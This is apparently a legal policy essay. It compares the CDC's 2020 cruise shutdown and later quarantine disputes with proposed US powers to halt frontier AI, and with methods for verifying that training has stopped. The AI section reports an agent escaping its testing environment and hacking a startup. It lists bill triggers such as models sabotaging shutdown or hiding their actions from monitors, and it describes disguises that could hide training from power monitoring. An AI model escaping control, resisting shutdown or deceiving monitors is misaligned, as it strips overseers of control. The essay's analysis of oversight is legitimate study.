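The Supreme Court had left the eviction ban in place two months earlier. Justice Brett Kavanaugh already thought the ban unlawful, but he voted to leave it in place because the CDC planned to end it within weeks. Four other justices would have ended it at once. Kavanaugh's vote suggests that judges may allow a ban to continue if it is due to end soon, even if they think the agency lacks the power to impose it. The CDC lost that advantage by reimposing the ban after it had expired.

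Cruise companies would also need time to get a judge to act. Florida's suit took 15 weeks from filing to the injunction taking effect. At that pace, a 30-day order like the first No Sail Order would expire before a court stopped it, even if the CDC extended it once by two months. A judge could move faster if the companies asked for emergency relief on the first day. They had no reason to ask in March 2020, since most had already stopped sailing.

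### The mask cases and the end of *Chevron*

In February 2021 the CDC used Section 361 to require masks on public transport and in airports and stations. Two judges in Merryday's district reached conflicting rulings on the order within eleven days.

They disagreed about whether masks count as "sanitation", one of the words on the statute's list. On 18 April 2022 Judge Kathryn Mizelle held that sanitation means cleaning something, not keeping it clean, so masks do not qualify. She vacated the order nationwide. Misrahi reports that on 29 April another judge held in *Wall v. CDC* that masks are sanitation because they limit the spread of an airborne virus. The government had feared conflicting rulings and had tried to move Mizelle's case to the judge who was hearing *Wall*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Health Freedom Defense Fund, Inc. v. Biden*, Mizelle refused,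 calling the fear of "warring nationwide injunctions" unfounded because the plaintiffs had not asked for one.

The appeals court never chose between the two readings. In *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. President of the United States* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit vacated Mizelle's decision as moot. The Network for Public Health Law's *The CDC Transportation Mask Mandate and Mootness* (2023) explains that the mask order would have ended anyway when the federal health emergency expired on 11 May 2023. That December, the Eleventh Circuit (2023) found Wall's challenge moot on the same ground, along with a challenge to the rule requiring travellers to test negative before flying to the United States.

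If the judge in *Wall* was right about sanitation, the CDC could require masks on cruise ships, and probably ventilation that keeps infected air out of the corridors. If Mizelle was right, even these mild conditions are in doubt. Neither reading gives much support to a ban on sailing, which is hard to describe as sanitation.

The CDC also lost a rule of interpretation that favoured agencies. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from a 1984 case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to work out the best reading themselves. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new, but the CDC first claimed power over the whole cruise industry 76 years after Congress passed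 Section 361.

*Loper Bright* probably changes less for the CDC than for other agencies. The majority in the eviction case did not mention *Chevron* or defer to the agency. Judges must still respect a choice that Congress has left to an agency, and Section 361 lets officials judge which measures are necessary. The CDC could rely on this when choosing, for example, between inspecting a ship and disinfecting it. But a court would decide for itself which kinds of measures the statute allows, and the CDC lost on that question in Florida.

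### Quarantine orders after the hantavirus outbreak of 2026

The government still uses its power over individuals. In the spring of 2026 the Andes virus, a hantavirus, broke out on the MV Hondius, a Dutch cruise ship in the South Atlantic. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodent droppings, but the Andes virus may in rare cases pass from person to person. ABC News' *Quarantine comes to an end for the last of the hantavirus ship* (2026) reports 13 cases, three of them fatal. About 25 Americans had been on board. Seven had left before anyone documented the outbreak, and officials let them watch for symptoms at home. The other 18 went to the National Quarantine Unit in Omaha, Nebraska.

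Officials at first called the stay voluntary. But when passenger Angela Perryman and at least one other person tried to leave, they received orders on 18 May to stay until the end of the month, according to NPR's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine*. The federal government had not issued a mandatory quarantine order since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and had done so only once before in about half a century.

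Perryman wanted to finish her quarantine at home in Florida. Federal officials insisted on a daily visit and round-the-clock surveillance by police or other public officials, while Florida offered one temperature and symptom check a day. A medical review under Michael Bell of the CDC found Florida's offer reasonable, and on 11 June Bell recommended letting her go home. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered her to stay anyway (Swenson and Stobbe, 2026, *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine*). The department said that Florida had rejected its terms and that she had to remain in quarantine for her own protection and her community's.

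She left on 21 June, at the end of the 42 days that hantavirus symptoms have taken to appear in past outbreaks. ABC News reported no illness among the eight passengers who stayed to the end. Perryman had told NPR that she planned to challenge her confinement, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the orders would have survived a challenge. In May Larry Gostin, who helped shape the current quarantine regulations, told NPR that the evidence for the CDC was "very strong". James Hodge of Arizona State University thought Perryman could argue that the government had violated due process, since it had not shown that she would break a quarantine at home. Swenson and Stobbe report that by June Gostin was calling her detention "an egregious violation" of her rights. He had good reason to change his mind, since she had gone five weeks without symptoms, the government's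 own reviewer had backed home quarantine, and ten other passengers had already gone home from Omaha.

The government had a much stronger legal basis for this quarantine than it would have for an order to stop every cruise ship in US waters. Section 361 has separate subsections on detaining individuals, so officials did not have to rely on the phrase "other measures". They also had a named person with a known exposure, and they based the length of her quarantine on the incubation period. An industry-wide order would have none of these supports.

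The dispute also shows that it is hard to predict from an official's general views how they will use the power. In 2020 the vice president overruled the CDC director to shorten the ban on cruises. In 2026 a health secretary known for opposing lockdowns overruled a CDC reviewer to prolong a quarantine. Florida, which had sued to limit the CDC's power, refused to watch a Florida resident as closely as the federal health department wanted, and that refusal became the department's reason for holding her.

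### A wider list of powers

In 2022 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, recommended that Congress rewrite Section 361. As Misrahi summarizes the proposal, the list would expressly include regulation of international and interstate travel, masks, restrictions on mass gatherings, and occupancy limits, "as well as other necessary powers".

For its most far-reaching measures, the CDC would need either an individual risk assessment or three findings by the health secretary:

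- A public health emergency exists.
- Quarantine, inspection and the other traditional measures would not be effective.
- State, local and tribal rules are insufficient.

Express power over travel would remove the CDC's biggest problem in the Florida case. The third finding would have required the agency to examine what the states were doing, which it failed to do in 2020. But the new list ends with an open phrase much like the disputed one, so courts would again have to decide how far it extends. The findings also restrict when the CDC may act but not how long a measure may last, and a secretary who wanted a ban would be the one certifying the need for it.

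The Academies also urged the CDC to write definitions, procedures and standards for broad orders even if Congress did nothing. That would make the CDC's decisions more predictable, but a regulation cannot give the agency a power that the statute does not. The same limit applies to two regulatory changes that Misrahi suggests. One would state that the CDC may refuse free pratique as long as a ship can leave for a foreign port. The other would define testing equipment and cabin ventilation as "inspection" or "sanitation". The second has a better chance in court because it stays close to the measures listed in the statute.

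### Emergency directives that expire

Misrahi also proposes copying the law on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks. The TSA can issue a security directive immediately, without notice and comment, if it decides that one is needed to protect transport security. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board ratifies it. The board consists of the heads of several cabinet departments, or their deputies, and a representative of the National Security Council. An airline that cannot carry out a directive must propose another way to achieve the same purpose.

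The TSA issued its own mask directives during the pandemic, and in *Corbett v. TSA* (2021) a federal appeals court in Washington upheld them as a reasonable way to keep transport safe. The courts did not clearly uphold the CDC's power to impose much the same requirement under Section 361, so the requirement had a much more secure legal basis under the TSA's statute.

Under such a system, the No Sail Order of 14 March 2020 would have needed the board's approval by 12 June, and the Conditional Sailing Order would have needed it by 28 January 2021. By that second date, operators had been waiting three months for instructions on the second phase, and the approval deadline would have given someone outside the CDC a reason to ask why.

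The board would be a weak check on the White House, however, because its members serve the president. A board of cabinet officers might have approved every extension in the spring of 2020 and then ended the ban that autumn for the same reasons Pence did. Congress could require its own vote after 90 days, which would also answer the objection that an agency was making decisions that belong to Congress. But a necessary measure could then lapse because Congress was deadlocked.

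### Bills of health

The CDC could pursue one proposal without new legislation. Section 366 of the Public Health Service Act requires a ship leaving a foreign port for the United States to carry a bill of health, a document describing its sanitary history and condition, unless regulations provide otherwise, as they have since at least 1956. Misrahi suggests reviving the requirement, perhaps only in declared emergencies, and replacing the paper document with attestations like those that cruise operators signed in 2020.

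He argues that Section 366 is in some ways broader than Section 361. It authorizes rules to secure "the best sanitary condition" of ships, cargoes, passengers and crews. Ships must obey these rules before departure, during the voyage and on arrival, and a ship that has not complied may not enter a US port or land its passengers. Because the section applies to people as well as ships, he thinks it could cover mask rules.

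Misrahi acknowledges that the section has limits. It does not cover ships that sail only between US ports. The International Health Regulations, which bind members of the World Health Organization, also forbid countries to demand health documents other than those the regulations list.

A court might well also object to Misrahi's reading of "best", which he supports with a dictionary. Judges who call Section 361 a "wafer-thin reed" are unlikely to read a large new power into one word, and Judge Merryday had already counted bills of health as part of a modest system for inspecting arrivals.

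Bills of health would also work better for a permit system than for a ban. They let a ship in if it meets the standard, so the CDC could use them to require testing or isolation cabins. The agency could stop the whole industry only by setting a standard that no ship could meet, and a court would probably see that as a ban.

None of these proposals appears to have become law. Section 361 still contains the list that Congress wrote in 1944.

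### The CDC's maritime staff

A new permit system would also need staff. In 2023 the CDC normally split its maritime work between two offices, according to Misrahi. One tracked illness and death on cruise and cargo ships and helped quarantine stations investigate outbreaks of diseases such as measles and tuberculosis. The other was the Vessel Sanitation Program.

The Maritime Unit that reviewed the companies' plans in 2020 was a temporary merger of the two. The CDC would probably have to form a similar unit before it could certify ships, and it might also need new funding. Cruise lines pay for the sanitation programme through inspection fees, which would presumably stop if the ships stopped sailing.

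## Legal powers to halt frontier AI compared with the No Sail Order

People who warn about AI often compare it with pandemics. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research group, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison is about the size of the dangers and doesn't cover what a government may order a company to do about them. Nobody seems to have proposed the cruise shutdown as a model for a halt order, meaning a government order to stop the training, internal use or deployment of AI models. The comparison between the two therefore needs testing, and this section tests only the legal part.

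Congress has never passed a statute for halting AI development, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force one company's best models offline, much as the CDC had used quarantine law against cruise lines. Bills now before Congress would expressly authorize a halt, which would avoid the main objection in the Florida case, that Congress had not authorized the CDC's order. But the most detailed bill would make it harder to stop a whole industry than it was for the CDC in March 2020.

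### The laws available in 2024

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, published *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of statutes that the government might use to track and license AI chips and the creation and release of advanced models. The survey found that existing law could not support a complete system, though several statutes might support parts of one.

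It put the Defense Production Act first. Congress passed that law during the Korean War to steer industry towards military needs, and has since extended it to other emergencies. One part lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, the government could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its safety requirements, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. But no president had used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the government used the Act to increase the supply of goods such as masks and ventilators. A halt order would instead use the Act to prevent production, so judges might distrust it as they distrusted the CDC's new reading of Section 361.

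In 2023 President Biden used the Act for a much milder measure, requiring developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. Critics made the same complaint, that the Act was about production, "not restriction". The survey calls the objection legally weak. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

An agreement under section 708 of the same Act would be closer to how the cruise shutdown began, when CLIA's members jointly suspended cruises in March 2020. Rival companies that agree to halt work risk an antitrust suit, but section 708 gives them a defence if the president has approved the agreement. The survey lists an agreed pause, or an agreed pace for larger training runs, among the possible uses. The president could not use section 708 to force a developer to join.

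Three other statutes in the survey could reach AI companies in narrower or more doubtful ways:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president prohibit dealings with foreign parties in an emergency that arises largely abroad. It exempts "informational materials", and lawyers disagree on whether that covers model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices in an emergency. No president has ever used it. To close a data centre, the government might have to argue that it could serve as a navigational aid, which sounds about as promising as the argument that a cruise ship is an "article".
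- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It has reached settlements that made companies delete models built on illegally collected data, but it works case by case.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

Export controls came second in the survey. The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. Its rules define "export" so broadly that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, immediately and without public notice and comment, as it did with the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022.

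On 12 June 2026 the department issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two most advanced models of Anthropic, a leading US developer. Anthropic had to take both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the government's new role in model releases as a licensing system in practice.

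Like the CDC, the Commerce Department used a power over things that cross the border against a danger that the power was not written to address. Both measures also had effects beyond their wording. The CDC set conditions for ships entering port, which kept cruise lines from selling trips to Americans in Miami. The Commerce directive was aimed at foreign nationals, but American customers also lost access to the models.

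The Commerce Department probably had a stronger legal basis than the CDC. The current export statute, the Export Control Reform Act, dates from 2018, so a court could not say that the department had discovered a power in a law more than 75 years old. The statute also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and court review, which Florida used for its claims about notice and comment and arbitrary action. A developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a suit as slow as Florida's would have taken 15 weeks to stop the measure, which lasted less than three weeks.

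The survey identified free speech as the main legal difficulty with using export controls in this way. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules on publishing encryption software because they were prior restraints, or orders forbidding speech in advance. The objection is weaker for models like Anthropic's, whose weights are kept secret, since the government has long restricted exports of unpublished commercial software. It would be stronger for a developer that wanted to post its weights online, although the survey notes that weights are purely functional and that people can't read them as they would source code.

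Export controls are a poor basis for stopping training. A company that trains a model in the United States and gives no foreign national access to it has exported nothing. The controls could hinder a developer with many foreign researchers, but a complete halt would need some other legal authority.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, spent months negotiating a law that would grant such a power. Obernolte wanted a single federal standard that would override state AI laws, and he eventually persuaded Trahan to join him. Trahan wrote that she came to support a bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a commentary by LawAI, the institute behind the 2024 survey. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. In September it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee,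 according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

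- the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- it carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it escapes the control of its developer or user

A risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending", so nobody has to be hurt first. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk. The No Sail Order similarly did not cover government vessels.

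An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing that the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing before the Secretary or a hearing officer. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and the government has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.
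3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The Secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts.
4. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order. This requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts behind it, and lasts 90 days.
5. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but each one needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

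If a developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, describe how. The Secretary must lift the order once those criteria are met or the risk is no longer imminent, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. An order can also stop short of a full halt, for example by forbidding a particular use, barring some groups of users, or allowing the model to run only with certain safeguards.

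An order also covers modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by making a small change and renaming the model. By default, it covers later models trained largely on the halted model's outputs. The order would have to be amended to cover a new training run that made no use of the halted model.

The wording of the power over training has one weak point. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company could argue that a model halfway through its first training run has not reached that figure, so it is not yet a frontier model. The government could reply that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" such a model, and that a power over development would otherwise mean little. The government has the better argument, but a court might still reject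 it, since the Florida case was decided on wording no more obscure than this.

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review an order, and it could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The exception is a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that disputed only the evidence would have to wait up to 45 days. Under such a rule, the first No Sail Order's 30 days would have ended before anyone could ask a court to decide whether the facts justified it.

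Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department therefore couldn't use that risk to justify another directive like the one against Anthropic. It could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

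Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. A day earlier, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that one of the company's agents had escaped its testing environment and reached the internet. The agent had hacked a technology startup. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had probably written most of it before the news broke.

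Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident". This includes:

- a model's sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
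- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The thresholds for deaths and damage are much lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, and some incidents qualify without causing harm. But the Secretary cannot act on a forecast. Under the same rule, the CDC could have stopped the Grand Princess, which had an outbreak on board, but not a ship with no cases.

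An incident also has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI agent was in testing when it escaped, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the case that brought it into the news. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agent got out.

After an incident, the Secretary can order the company to take "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what happened. The bill lists stopping the model from running, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts, and shutting the model down, but not stopping training. An order "may include" these actions, so a government lawyer could claim that the list is only illustrative. A court that followed Judge Merryday would probably answer that all the listed actions concern a model in operation, and that halting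 training is a different kind of measure.

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from expensive AI systems and offer them to others. Before any emergency, these companies would have to build the technical means to shut their models down. The CDC had to demand response plans from cruise lines during an emergency, and most of those plans took months to complete. After a shutdown, the Secretary would also have to verify that the company had complied, which section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require.

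The Kill Switch Act has weaker provisions for ending an order. It sets no time limit on a shutdown and no criteria for lifting one. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request is denied if the Secretary does not reply within five days. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

### Later bills

More proposals followed in the autumn, and none has become law. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill switch bill. Senators saw no timetable for a vote on any of the pending AI bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

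Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A statutory ban would avoid the question of whether an agency had exceeded its powers, because Congress would have imposed it. But it would be less flexible than an emergency order, because only another act of Congress could end it.

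*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compared the three bills that were the main contenders by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, so the bill has lost its main Republican sponsor. It also no longer includes the clause on state laws that he wanted.

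Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement resembles the Conditional Sailing Order more than the No Sail Order. Independent organizations would check the models, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its backers, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require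 developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The cruise lines' long wait for instructions suggests that a developer whose model was halted during those 18 months might have no established standard to meet.

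### The designs side by side

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Dashes mark details that Hashim and colleagues do not give in their review.

| | No Sail Order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Outbreaks on some ships | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | A planned release of an advanced model | Government tests before use, or an emergency |
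| Finding | Cruise ships may be infected, and state measures are inadequate | The named model presents the risk; a preliminary view is enough for the first 45 days | A covered incident has occurred | Approval or refusal of the model | The model fails the standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Scope | All large cruise ships in US waters | Training, deployment or internal use of one developer's named models | Operation of one company's models | Release | Internal use and release; pace of development |
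| Length | 30 days, then three extensions of up to 100 days | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit | Until approval | – |
| Exit | End date, end of the health emergency, or the CDC's decision | Mandatory once the stated criteria are met or the risk is no longer imminent | No criteria | Approval | – |
| Court review | Ordinary suit in a federal district court | District court in Washington, after a final order; constitutional challenges to the Act at any time | Appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | – | – |
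| Maximum penalty | For an organization, $200,000 per event, or $500,000 if someone dies; a year in prison for individuals | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for wilful breaches | $20 million a day | – | – |

The penalties reflect the size of the companies. A fine of $200,000 would matter little to a business that spends billions of dollars on computing, while $10 million a day would total $900 million over a 90-day order. Neither section 8 nor the Kill Switch Act compensates companies that obey, and the CDC did not compensate cruise lines either.

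### One order for each developer

The CDC stopped every large cruise ship with one document, but an order under section 8 has to name a developer and the models it covers. To stop all frontier training, the Secretary would need a separate order for each company, and each final order would need evidence about that company's models. Each company could also demand its own hearing.

The FRONTIER Act's time limits would matter less than the need to make separate decisions for each company. Under the Act's timetable, the first No Sail Order would have run from 14 March to 28 April 2020, a final order to 27 July, and a renewal to 25 October. A second renewal would have covered the last days of October. The CDC also made four decisions, but under the Act the government would have had to make all four for every cruise company, with fresh evidence each time after the first.

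The CDC stopped issuing ship-by-ship orders in March 2020 because it thought the danger lay in how cruise ships operate. An AI regulator might reach a similar conclusion, for example if it feared that competition was pushing all developers to cut corners. Section 8 has no finding that covers such a danger. The Secretary might have good evidence against the most advanced model and much less against a rival's weaker one, and the rival could then keep training while the leader was halted.

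There are few frontier developers, so the paperwork for a sector-wide stop would be manageable at first. The Secretary could issue several provisional orders on the same day, each based on a preliminary determination. Keeping the orders in force would be harder, because each would need a full finding within 45 days.

### Would these powers survive the Florida court's objections?

Judge Merryday's main objection was that Congress had not authorized anything like the CDC's permit system. The FRONTIER Act would overcome this objection for training, deployment and internal use, all of which it names. The Kill Switch Act would do so for models in operation. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would give the government express power to block models, which the CDC never had for cruise ships. The major questions doctrine would then be little obstacle, since it requires only clear authorization. The Commerce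 Department's directive against Anthropic is more vulnerable to the objection, because a court could doubt that Congress passed an export law to take a product away from American customers.

The judge also thought that Section 361, on the CDC's reading, gave the agency unlimited power. Section 8 sets clearer limits. It covers only models above a computing threshold and dangers above a certain size, and each order expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The Secretary can renew an order any number of times, which is a weakness, though a court could review each renewal. The Kill Switch Act is weaker on this point because a shutdown could last indefinitely.

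Requiring a separate order for each developer is a procedural advantage. The judge treated the Conditional Sailing Order as a rule requiring notice and comment, largely because it governed a whole class of ships. An order against one company's models, based on evidence about those models, is much closer to an individual decision. If the Secretary sent every developer the same order with general conditions, a court might again treat it as a rule.

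Section 8 also deals with his complaint that the CDC's requirements were vague and kept changing. A developer would learn from the order itself what it had to do to get the order lifted.

Section 8 would have made it harder for Florida to sue. The state would have had to bring its case in Washington rather than Florida. It could have argued from the start that Congress had delegated too much power, but it would have had to wait for a final order before arguing that the CDC had exceeded its statutory power.

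### The case against emergency powers

One argument against these powers is that they put too much trust in one official. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Politicians overruled CDC officials on the 2020 cruise ban and the 2026 hantavirus quarantine. A Secretary could likewise ignore good advice in order to punish a company that had criticized the president or protect one that had supported him.

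The limits on court review make this worse, because a halted developer could lose customers and fall behind its rivals before a judge looked at the evidence. The Secretary must send a provisional order to Congress within three days but need not publish it, so the public might not learn the reasons for weeks. Supporters of these limits can answer that a court might otherwise freeze an order when speed matters most. The hearing and the 45-day limit are a reasonable compromise, but the department that issued the order also holds the hearing.

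The constitutional exception may also be too narrow. It protects a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly protect a claim that a particular order violates the developer's freedom of speech. A developer forbidden to publish its weights would probably bring that claim anyway, and courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring it.

Another objection is that a Secretary who wanted to stop a training run would have to predict what an unfinished model might do, possibly without any earlier disaster to support the prediction. In March 2020, the CDC could count infections on the Diamond Princess. The definition of catastrophic risk also closely follows a 2025 California law, which uses it to decide what developers must disclose and report. A level of risk that justifies a report does not necessarily justify a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act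 does not require the government to predict harm, but it makes the government wait until something has gone wrong.

The government might also be unable to use the power well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the work the Under Secretary's office would have to do, including licensing outside evaluators, reviewing incident reports, updating the thresholds and advising on emergency orders. It criticizes the bill for doing so little to set that office up. Despite decades of experience inspecting ships, the CDC had to set up a special unit just to review cruise lines' plans.

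In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan promised that the original bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". That promise is hard to reconcile with a power to suspend training, which would slow a developer down whenever the Secretary used it. Some critics worry more about laws that are too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it already was to keep a dangerous model off the market. The exclusivity clause in the July FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk, because the government could not fall back on an older law to stop the same danger if section 8 proved too slow or too narrow in an emergency.

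## Would an AI training halt work as the cruise halt did?

A power to halt frontier training is of little use if the government can't tell whether companies have obeyed. The CDC could check easily, because anyone at the port of Miami could see that the ships carried no passengers. An AI regulator would find checking harder, though a data centre, unlike a ship, can't leave the country.

### Telling whether training has stopped

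From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or running a finished one for users (inference). Switching off all the chips would remove the need to tell which it is doing, but it would also cut off everyone who relies on existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban large-scale training but let existing services continue, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference.

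Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how they might do it:

1. Inspectors count the AI chips at each known site and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed.
2. They set aside sites that are too small to take part in a large training run.
3. At the other sites, the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, for example by re-running some of the jobs at a data centre that both sides trust.
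4. The operator shows that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a prohibited run.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. A run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

A site with 5,000 chips would need 19 months for this, so it could not break a 90-day halt on its own. Twenty such sites working together efficiently could finish in a month. Scher and Thiergart therefore regard distributed training, which splits one run among many sites, as a serious difficulty. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Satellite and infrared images could help find hidden sites, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), but training spread over thousands of home computers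 would escape any check limited to AI chips.

One remedy is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text answers to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

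Another way to detect training is to measure electricity use. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's supply. When the operator hid nothing, their method found at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises they then tried, only extreme variation in the work done per cycle was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result.

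The meter detects the rhythm, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, saying that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector on one real chip, using a probe clamped to its power supply. The detector learned what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could ignore any alarm confined to a single chip. A dishonest operator could undermine the method by training a model while inspectors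 recorded the "permitted" work. In one test, adding 18 short stretches of training to 340 of permitted work made the detector miss one kind of hidden training.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the tools for a halt by readiness. They rated tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and monitoring them continuously "high", and chips that report their own location or restrict their own use "low". The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, but by their grades an automatic system is not yet ready.

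On-site inspectors would probably be enough for a halt of a month or two at a few American companies. Scher and Thiergart were considering a government determined to cheat, whereas a company that cheated would need its own engineers to keep quiet. A long or worldwide halt would need tools that barely exist.

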